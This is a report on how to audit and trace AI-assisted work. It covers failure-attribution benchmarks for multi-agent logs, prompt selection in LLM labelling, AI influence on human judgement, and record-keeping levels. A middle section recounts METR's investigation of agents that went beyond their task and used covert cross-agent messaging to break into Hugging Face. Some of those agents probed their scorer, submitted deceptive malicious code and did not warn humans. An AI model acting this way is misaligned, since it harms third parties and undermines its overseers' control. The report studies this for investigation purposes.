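Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems for particular questions, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and has logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

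The team then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. When it read each log all at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, the best result for that task. The best result for finding the right step was only 14.2%, achieved when GPT-4o read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first error it detected. Reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing did.

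GPT-4o did better on the short logs when it knew the correct answer to the original question. Reading step by step, it found the right step in 25.5% of them with the answer and 15.3% without it. On the long logs, knowing the answer made no real difference, so checking the conclusion first may not help a challenger who has trouble finding the decisive step in a long log.

The methods were unreliable about any single run, but their results were more useful in aggregate. Across the long logs, all the methods attributed the most decisive errors to the agent operating the web browser, as the experts did. A developer could use that finding to decide what to repair.

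Models often choose a step that comes after the decisive one. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends later steps trying to recover. Those failed attempts look worse than the click that made them necessary. In the pump trajectory, a reader might similarly blame the checker, whose repeated search could not have found what the original search missed.

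Their remedy is to pass some of the blame back. A language model's activations give each step a score for how much it looks like an error. The method then computes a new score for step $i$:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

Here $S_i$ is the step's own score, $w_{i,t}$ estimates how much a later step $t$ draws on it, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much blame to pass back. Suppose the search in the pump trajectory scores 0.5 and the repeated check scores 0.8. The steps that draw on the search have a weighted average score of 0.6, while the only step after the check scores 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$, the search totals 1.1 and the check 0.9, so the method picks the search.

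Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, also trace errors backwards, but they first have an AI model turn the log into a graph whose links show what each part of the run used from earlier parts. A second model starts from a suspicious point and follows the links back, checking each against the original log. With Claude Opus 5, this raised the number of short logs in which the system found the right step from 58 to 69 out of 125 (46.4% to 55.2%).

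Newer models do much better than GPT-4o even without such aids. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, when asked directly, found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The table compares some results from systems that did not know the correct answer.

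| Who did the test, and how | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues: Opus 5, whole log at once | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues: Opus 5 with the graph | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues: Qwen3.5-9B, blame passed back | 47.6% | 34.5% |
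| Zheng and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues: Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Small differences between the rows mean little because the teams tested on different subsets of the logs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used half of them, and Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with only 28 long logs, so one log changes the score by 3.6 points. Accuracy has still clearly improved since 2025, but even the best result on long logs is below 50%, so a challenger should treat a model's answer as a suggestion about where to start reading.

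Scores that count near misses can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Bakish and colleagues' system came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of the short logs, but those logs have at most ten steps, and a three-step margin covers up to seven of them. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out of a similar test because the margin would have inflated the scores.

A model's activations may also contain information from the log that its answer doesn't reflect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from a model's activations. With the small model Qwen 7B, the classifier was right in 47.6% of the short logs, while no prompting method exceeded 14.3%. But the classifier was trained on the experts' labels, so it may partly have learned where they tend to place the error. A challenger with one log and no labels could not train such a classifier.

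### Logs with more than one right answer

Some of the apparent mistakes are reasonable answers to an unclear question. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked the labels of 29 long logs from Who&When and found 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors. Five involved poor coordination. In one of these, the agent in charge told the web agent to click a button that did not exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so both were at fault. In seven of the 14, they saw no clear error at the labelled step.

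GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 logs with clear labels but only 7% of the 14 with uncertain labels. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the uncertain logs may also have been harder to understand.

The experts' instructions add to the ambiguity. The formal definition picks the earliest decisive error, but the guidelines told the experts to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake and then a step by that agent. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. Someone following the guidelines could reasonably blame the checker in the pump trajectory, since its job was to catch this kind of error.

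Ma and colleagues' remedy is to test the suspected step by changing it. Their system, also called DoVer, works in four stages.

1. It splits the log into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a model suggests which step went wrong and why.
3. The model writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction that one agent gave another.
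4. The system restores the run to that point, makes the correction and lets the agents continue.

For the pump trajectory, DoVer could keep step 1, change the instruction to the searcher so that it looks for "pump" alone, and let the remaining agents run. The suggestion gains support if they reach the right conclusion and loses support if they follow the correction but still fail.

DoVer turned 18% of the failed runs into successes on one set of questions and 28% on another. With different agent software and a set of mathematics problems, it turned 49% of failed runs into successes. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suggested causes, depending on the difficulty of the tasks, and left the rest undecided.

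A successful correction shows that someone could have repaired the run at that point. The original step may still have been reasonable, because a helpful new instruction can make up for an error elsewhere. The run might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. A challenger can check for this by repeatedly continuing the run from the same point, with and without the correction.

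A log alone isn't enough to restore a run. DoVer also needs the state of the system at each step, including the messages each model had received and, for a web agent, its browsing history. The pump company could save a fixed copy of its emails and search it again. But once an agent has sent a message or bought shares, nobody can restore the earlier state without a simulation of the recipient or the market.

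*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the requirement that a single correction could rescue the run. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues point out that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that build on each other, and that people labelling logs usually can't run the corrected version. They define a step as contributing to the failure if it was wrong given what came before, no later step corrected it, and it helped cause the failure. A log can have several such steps. In the pump trajectory, both the narrow search and the useless check would probably qualify.

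This describes many failures more fairly, and a challenger can apply it without restoring anything. But someone still has to judge from the log alone whether a step helped cause the failure. Ma and colleagues developed their method because such judgements are untested guesses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the inquiry into the incident. It was probably the hardest test so far of what outsiders can learn from agents' logs. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 trajectories with the models' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

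OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, which asks them to break into a program using one particular flaw. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board there, and about 700 joined the attack. METR reconstructed the main events, with times in UTC.

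| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late on 8 July | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board by asking for help |
| 9 July, morning | Another agent takes over its research and begins assigning work to others |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others soon join the attack |
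| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

### What the reasoning added

The investigators also changed the likely explanation of why the agents did it. The Decoder's earlier article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that would mark their attempts) worked.

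The agents had quickly worked out on the message board how to generate the secret code that proved success on any task. But their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read their logs and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code. An investigator with only the list of actions would have struggled to explain why agents that could already generate the code went on to attack another company.

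To measure motives, METR had an AI analyst examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analyst found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' trajectories. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or trajectories were for about 30%. The two motives were often hard to tell apart, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The evidence also comes mostly from chains of thought, which can leave out things that affected a model's behaviour.

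The agents' reasoning is harder to dismiss where it counts against them. Many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave its reason for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR also searched for agents that had considered warning a human. It found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

### Was there a decisive step?

It is hard to blame the agent that started the main message board, because another would probably have started something similar if it hadn't. A different board had already been running for about five hours, and the agent that started the main one didn't know about it. Agents also independently invented the same conventions, such as a separate mailbox for each agent. Another agent might have found the credentials if the first hadn't, since others were looking for them.

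Hundreds of agents were pursuing the same goal, so there may be no single action whose removal would have prevented the break-in. The conditions they shared may explain it better. METR argues that agents looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible, and that the shared store then allowed them to find each other. An investigator might also question OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the store on 26 June, and OpenAI had replaced it with a fresh copy before restarting. People made that decision, so it would not appear as a step in any agent's trajectory. METR's agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the company had handled the earlier problem.

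A rerun with only solvable tasks would help to test METR's explanation, but METR couldn't do one. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR could use only the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could describe in detail what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but it couldn't test whether the main model would behave differently under other conditions.

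### Reading more than people can read

Many of the trajectories were millions of tokens long. At an ordinary speed, a person would need about 150 hours to read a trajectory of three million tokens, so three people could not have read 1,300 trajectories in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

METR ran twelve scans over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. For every stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote its conclusions. The investigators checked selected passages themselves. They also matched messages to the agents that had written and read them, because few messages made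 sense out of context.

Reading a scan's results can reveal false alarms but not the cases it missed. The search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten hits, at least four of which were wrong. To estimate how many cases a scan missed, people have to label a random sample of the material without seeing the scan's results, and then compare the two. If they find 20 real cases in the sample and the scan flagged 15 of them, it probably misses about a quarter, and its total needs adjusting upwards. Labelling takes many hours when each log is so long, and METR's staff could only spot-check as much as time allowed.

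They did catch some serious errors. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of trajectories. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

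GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. METR did not notice it lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, though that model could also make mistakes or be biased in the agents' favour.

### Missing pieces and missing times

OpenAI chose the investigators' first set of about 285 trajectories by searching for signs of the intrusion. The set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. Working from it, METR mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had assigned work to the others. The mistake became clear on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much larger set.

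METR tested the larger set by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to their authors. It found the exact action that had sent the message in 93 cases and a likely or certain author in six more. The Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 runs from about 95% to nearly 100%. Many trajectories had short gaps or ended early, so METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is enough to establish the main sequence of events, but not to rule out something that only one or two agents did. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the trajectories, though METR found only small changes.

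The trajectories had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw the time $T_a$ at entry $a$ of its log and $T_b$ at entry $b$, the estimate for an entry $k$ between them is

$$T_k \approx T_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(T_b - T_a)$$

If the clock read 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:20 at entry 140, entry 110 gets an estimated time of 14:05. The method assumes that every entry took equally long. METR tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence for the long gaps between them, where errors are likely to be larger. An error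 of a few hours could make an agent that copied an idea appear to have had it first.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it limited METR to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the removals it points out, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR took no payment for the work beyond the free credits.

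### The access an investigation needs

Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a list of the access that outside researchers need after a serious incident. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with the access METR had at OpenAI.

| Access | What it would allow | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
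| Complete trajectories, or the environments the agents worked in | Reconstructing what happened | Trajectories covering most of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Asking how the company made and selected the logs | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Scanning the training data with AI classifiers | Finding out how often similar incidents happened in training | Outside the agreed scope |
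| Retraining without parts of the data | Testing whether those parts produced the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

METR lists retraining as helpful for the most thorough investigations. It is also by far the most expensive item, and normally only the developer could do it. Scanning the training data would be cheaper and could show that a model had often been rewarded for similar behaviour. But those rewards may not have caused the behaviour, and retraining without those examples would test that more directly.

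## Tracing the step from AI output to human conclusion

METR's investigators traced nearly every message on the agents' main board, but no agent's log contained OpenAI's decision to restart the tests. The pump analyst's assistant kept a simpler log with the same gap. It ends with 400 labels, and she wrote in her report that nobody at the company knew about the leak before April. The assistant's software could not record everything she did between getting the labels and reaching that conclusion.

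| What the analyst may have done | What could show it | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tried other prompts and dropped the results | The full history of her account | Whether she also used another account |
| Edited an answer | The output next to the final text | Why she changed it |
| Checked a label | The mail program's log of opened emails | How carefully she read |
| Held the view already | A dated note from before she used the assistant | Whether she would have kept that view |

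Edits are the easiest of these to trace if someone kept the first draft, but Draft One did not keep it. Timestamps can help check an analyst's account of her work. If the analyst says she reviewed all 369 rejected emails, and the mail program shows that she opened them all within ten minutes, she averaged less than two seconds on each. Discarded attempts and earlier beliefs are harder to trace.

### Choosing among prompts and outputs

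Suppose a claim is false, but each wording of a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a result that seems to support it. If someone tries 20 wordings and they err independently, the chance that at least one supports the claim is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

A reader who saw only the successful wording would have no idea that the odds had favoured finding something.

Different wordings usually don't err independently, because they go to the same model with the same documents. If all 20 always erred together, the chance of at least one error would stay at 5%. If they formed four independent groups of five, and the wordings within each group always erred together, it would be about 19%. The chance could also be higher than the 64% for independent wordings, reaching 100% if no two wordings ever erred together.

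In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much these choices matter when language models label texts for social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the models' labels and once with human labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

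At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed none. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

The seven best models gave false positives about 27% of the time on average, and each task had at least 35 combinations. If the combinations had erred independently, at least one would almost always have given a false positive. At least one did so only 69.7% of the time, close to the 72% expected from four independent tries. This is probably partly because some hypotheses were more prone to false positives than others, since false positives were most common where the human labels had come close to showing a difference.

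A rate of 27% is also far above the 5% that a standard significance test is supposed to allow. The test accounts for luck in which texts the researcher sampled, but not for a model that keeps mislabelling the texts of one group. Researchers can therefore reach a wrong conclusion even without cherry-picking. Baumann and colleagues averaged false positives with missed and reversed effects, and found that a single combination led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

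Yang and Wang's *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses a simulation to show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how its errors affect a conclusion. In the simulation, a drug's true effect on the rate of a side effect is 1.0. A labeller that makes random mistakes 15% of the time gives an estimate of 0.62. A labeller with 93.6% accuracy gives 0.37 because it mostly misses side effects in patients who took the drug, while one with 93.8% accuracy gives 1.43 because it mostly misses them in the comparison group.

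Yang and Wang also rescored essays from a trial of reading lessons in 30 American schools. The original human scores gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models all showed that the lessons helped, but the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. In a second study, about how Russian state television assigned credit and blame for economic news, changing the model could reverse the finding.

Human labels involve choices too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the disagreements were concentrated on the same ambiguous texts. So when a model and a person disagree, the person isn't always right. This finding only partly answers Baumann and colleagues,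 because they had removed texts on which their human labellers disagreed, though many of their texts had just one human label. Human labels are also harder to redo, since someone who dislikes a result can rewrite a prompt in a minute but would need much longer to hire and train another labeller.

Newer models have reduced the problem on some tasks. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) asked models whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or an AI. Public chatbots did not exist then, so every "AI" label was presumably wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes with a plain prompt when it read the reviews one at a time, but it labelled 13 "AI" when it read them in batches of ten. None of the five tested models from April and May 2026 labelled more than 2% of the reviews "AI" under any set-up.

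A person can also be selective when turning numbers into words, so a challenger should compare the numbers with the sentence that sums them up. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested for this in AI agents that analysed data and wrote up their findings. Adding a belief to the prompt barely moved the agents' estimates but changed their verdicts. One agent quoted a preset decision rule in 10 of 20 conclusions without the added belief, but in only 2 of 20 with it.

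### What a log of every attempt can expose

With a log of all 20 attempts, a reader can see whether one supported the claim or 18 did. If the claim were false, an average of one attempt in 20 would still support it at the usual 5% significance threshold. The reader can also divide that threshold by the number of attempts, so that a single result has to reach 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%, however the attempts depend on one another. But it works only if the significance test is sound, and a model that consistently mislabels one group's texts can make it unsound.

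Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to document every combination of model and prompt they test. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) write in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that researchers are currently neither expected nor accustomed to report every prompt they tried. Researchers discard many prompts for legitimate reasons. For example, a researcher may drop a prompt because it did badly on a hand-labelled sample. This is good practice as long as the log shows that she judged the prompt on the sample before she saw how it affected her conclusion.

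A log covers one account or tool, but a person can use several. The pump analyst could try 19 prompts on her own phone and enter only the twentieth in the company's assistant. A full export, a digital signature and a fingerprint from the provider would confirm only that the twentieth attempt happened as recorded. Rerunning that prompt might also confirm it. Thomas and colleagues point out that a selected result can look reproducible because the same set-up may give similar outputs each time.

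The challenger can still look for signs of selection by writing, say, 20 new prompts that ask the analyst's question in other reasonable words, and running each one over all 400 emails. If the analyst chose her wording without regard to the result, and it is no more unusual than the challenger's, her prompt has only a 1 in 21 chance of producing the fewest "Relevant" labels. If it does produce the fewest, the challenger has a reason to ask what else she tried. She may have a good answer, such as that she was told to ask a narrower question. The challenger should report all 20 prompts too.

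Thomas and colleagues propose preventing selection by having the researcher publicly commit to the whole procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody can try out prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet. In their tests, 73.9% of the set-ups that gave a misleading result in the peer-review task failed to do so on the next model. The figure was 72.7% in a second task, where models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories and the later day actually had fewer about half the time.

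The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The team counted a result as misleading if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time. A model that guessed would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so if the next model was also guessing, it would fall short about 69% of the time. Still, a fresh test is meant to remove results that were only luck.

### Whether the answer changed the person's mind

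Suppose the analyst used one prompt and kept every answer. Her record would look the same whether the assistant convinced her that nobody knew about the leak or she had already believed it for months and wanted something to cite.

Researchers can tell whether an AI answer changed a person's view or reinforced it by asking for that view before and after the person sees the answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0% of cases. In another 28.7%, the AI agreed with them and they became more confident. Someone who saw only the AI's answer and the person's final position could not tell which had happened.

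Comparing the output with the final decision can also give a misleading picture of the AI's influence. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw a single treatment recommended by an AI system chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, but those who saw no advice also chose it 8.0% of the time. So about 30% of the matches might have happened without the AI.

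The physicians also adapted the advice. A panel of experts had rated every possible treatment, and always following the recommendation would have been optimal in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, though that difference could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it did far better if they picked a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, than if they picked one further away. A record of only whether they accepted the recommendation would list these decisions as rejections, even though the AI may have prompted them.

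In other settings, people often follow bad advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly varied whether the AI was right. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, people with access to the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. They followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, and having access to it made them more confident.

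### Whether people can tell how much it moved them

Several experiments suggest that an analyst could not reliably tell a challenger how much the assistant influenced her. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which people wrote about public issues with a tool that suggested how to finish their sentences. The writers' attitudes moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice the bias. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

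Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to rate products such as a camera and a dog leash after reading a description, and again after reading each of two further sources, an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. Whichever source came first strongly influenced their opinion, and only the reviews could undo that influence. The participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, even where the summary had changed their ratings more. This is limited evidence that they were unaware of the summary's influence, because a person can find a summary unhelpful and still know that it changed their mind.

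People sometimes notice when an AI has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. These participants reported feeling more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as any more correct or trustworthy. An analyst could therefore follow an AI's argument and still say truthfully that they didn't especially trust it.

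### What a record needs in order to show influence

For a numerical judgement, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final view}-\text{first view}}{\text{advice}-\text{first view}}$$

If someone forecasts 100 sales, the AI's forecast is 200 and the person settles on 140, they have moved 40% of the way towards the AI's forecast, so the weight on its advice is 0.4. In one experiment described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert.

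The basic record contains the advice and perhaps the person's final view, but without their initial view, nobody can work out how much weight they gave the advice. A person who ended at 140 after reading 200 may have started at 100 and moved 40% of the way, or started at 140 and ignored the advice. To show influence, a record therefore needs a dated view from before the person consulted the AI, the output they saw, and their view afterwards. For the pump analyst, the first entry might read "I think nobody knew, about 60% sure", and the last "about 95% sure".

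The analyst should write the first entry before she can use the assistant. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped giving that answer once they had the option of asking an AI. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, 44% admitted ignorance without AI and 3% with it. Paying people for correct answers raised the share with AI only to 8%. If the analyst opened the assistant before writing down her own view, she might already be surer than she would otherwise have been.

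These three entries show how far her view moved, but not necessarily why. If she also spoke to an engineer that afternoon, the engineer may have convinced her, so the record should list whatever else she consulted between entries. Researchers can measure the effect of advice on a group by randomly giving it to some people and not to others. They can't isolate its effect on one analyst this way, because they can't also observe her on the same day without her assistant.

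An unchanged view doesn't rule out influence either. The analyst might be 60% sure both before and after, yet she might have changed her mind if she had read email 212, which the assistant gave her a reason to skip. Oreskes's "sieve" raises the same problem because it affected which documents Oreskes saw. To trace that kind of influence, a challenger needs to know which documents the person read and which they left unopened.

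### Questioning the person

If nobody wrote down an earlier view, a challenger can ask about it later. In court, the other side's lawyer can do this through cross-examination, by questioning a witness under oath. The answers can reveal things that no log contains, as when Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not looked at the grant applications. But they depend on memory, and the expert in *Matter of Weber* could not recall his prompts.

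People can forget sooner than they expect whether an idea came from them or from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would then be right only about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. A trial may take place years after the work, so an honest witness could confidently claim credit for an idea that came from the AI.

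A lawyer will get more reliable answers by asking about acts that other evidence can confirm, such as "Did you open email 212?", than by asking "Would you have reached this view without the assistant?" To answer the second question, the witness has to guess about something that never happened.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, requires authors to submit a video with every paper for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools now let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding them, and that the organisers fear talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, at least one author must appear on screen and explain the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties, usually in 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the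 talk.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, and watching every talk once would take around 700 hours, so reviewers will most likely use the videos to check papers that already look suspicious. A recording also lacks the best feature of cross-examination, the chance to interrupt with a question the author hasn't prepared for. The conference won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the rule works.

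STOC also requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosures. A disclosure describes how the authors did the work, but readers have to trust it. Reviewers can use the video to judge for themselves how well an author understands the paper now.

That understanding may have come after the result. The videos were due two weeks after the papers, so an author could have submitted a proof found entirely by an AI system, studied it in the meantime and given an excellent talk. Another author might have found a proof unaided and explained it badly. This hardly matters for STOC's purpose, which is to have speakers who understand their papers, but it matters a great deal to a challenger who wants to know how someone reached a conclusion.

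If a challenger asks the pump analyst why email 212 is not relevant, she will probably reread it and give whatever reason seems best to her now. The challenger could instead give her ten new emails, some of which mention the pump in passing, and ask her to label them without the assistant. If she catches every mention, she could probably have caught the assistant's mistake by opening email 212.

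## Keeping a record that others can test

A challenger can give the pump analyst ten new emails at any time, but can test what she did in September only if she saved enough of it. She has to decide what to keep before she starts, because she can't recover a discarded answer or an unrecorded setting afterwards. The table sets out three levels of record, each adding to the one before it.

| Level | What to keep | What a challenger can find out |
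|---|---|---|
| Basic | Tool, version, prompts and outputs | What the person asked and what the system answered |
| Testable | Exact snapshot, settings, full context, tool results, every attempt, raw outputs and dates | Whether the same input gives the same answer again, and which parts of it make that answer more likely, while the model is still available |
| Investigable | Harness code, a saved copy of the environment, token probabilities and continued access to the model | The same things years later, and for single steps in an agent's run |

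These fields show which attempts the analyst discarded, but not what else she did with the answers. To show that, she also needs dated notes of her views and of what she read. Whether her conclusion is right still depends on the emails themselves.

At the testable level, her entry for email 212 would include the model snapshot instead of just "4.1", whether she had started a new chat, what the assistant had saved about her, and both answers if she had asked twice. Collecting all this by hand from a chat window 400 times would be tedious, but a short script could do most of it by sending each email through the provider's API and saving the whole request and response. The provider may still add hidden text, so she should note what she couldn't see.

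Keeping a record at the investigable level can also improve the work itself. If the provider returned token probabilities and the log recorded 0.65 for "Not" and 0.30 for "Relevant", the analyst would know that same afternoon that email 212 was a close call. She could read every email where the assistant's label had a probability below, say, 0.95. Continued access to the model is harder to arrange, and the surest way is to use an open-weight model and keep a copy.

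### Choosing a level

The right level of record-keeping depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do and how easily someone else could check the conclusion directly. Where the law sets a minimum, the only choice is how much to keep beyond it.

| | Easy to check directly | Hard to check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm if wrong | Basic | Basic, plus every attempt |
| Serious harm if wrong | Basic, plus everything needed for the check | Testable or investigable |

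A proof that passes Lean's kernel needs only a basic record, however important the theorem is, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernel again. An opponent could read all 400 pump emails in under seven hours, at a minute each, so the most useful thing the company can keep and hand over is the full set. If there were a million emails, the opponent would have to rely on the search, so the company should keep a testable record of it.

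An expert who uses AI to help divide blame for an explosion needs a testable record and dated notes of their own views, because nobody can look up the right answer. The investigable level makes sense for agents that spend money or send messages, because nobody can restore the earlier state of the world. It also makes sense when a dispute is likely to outlast the model.

### What existing proposals ask for

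Several groups have drawn up lists of what to keep. Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail for organisations that adapt and deploy language models. Binkyte and colleagues want researchers to publish a package describing their AI use, as many already do with data and code. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what researchers must report from what they should report.

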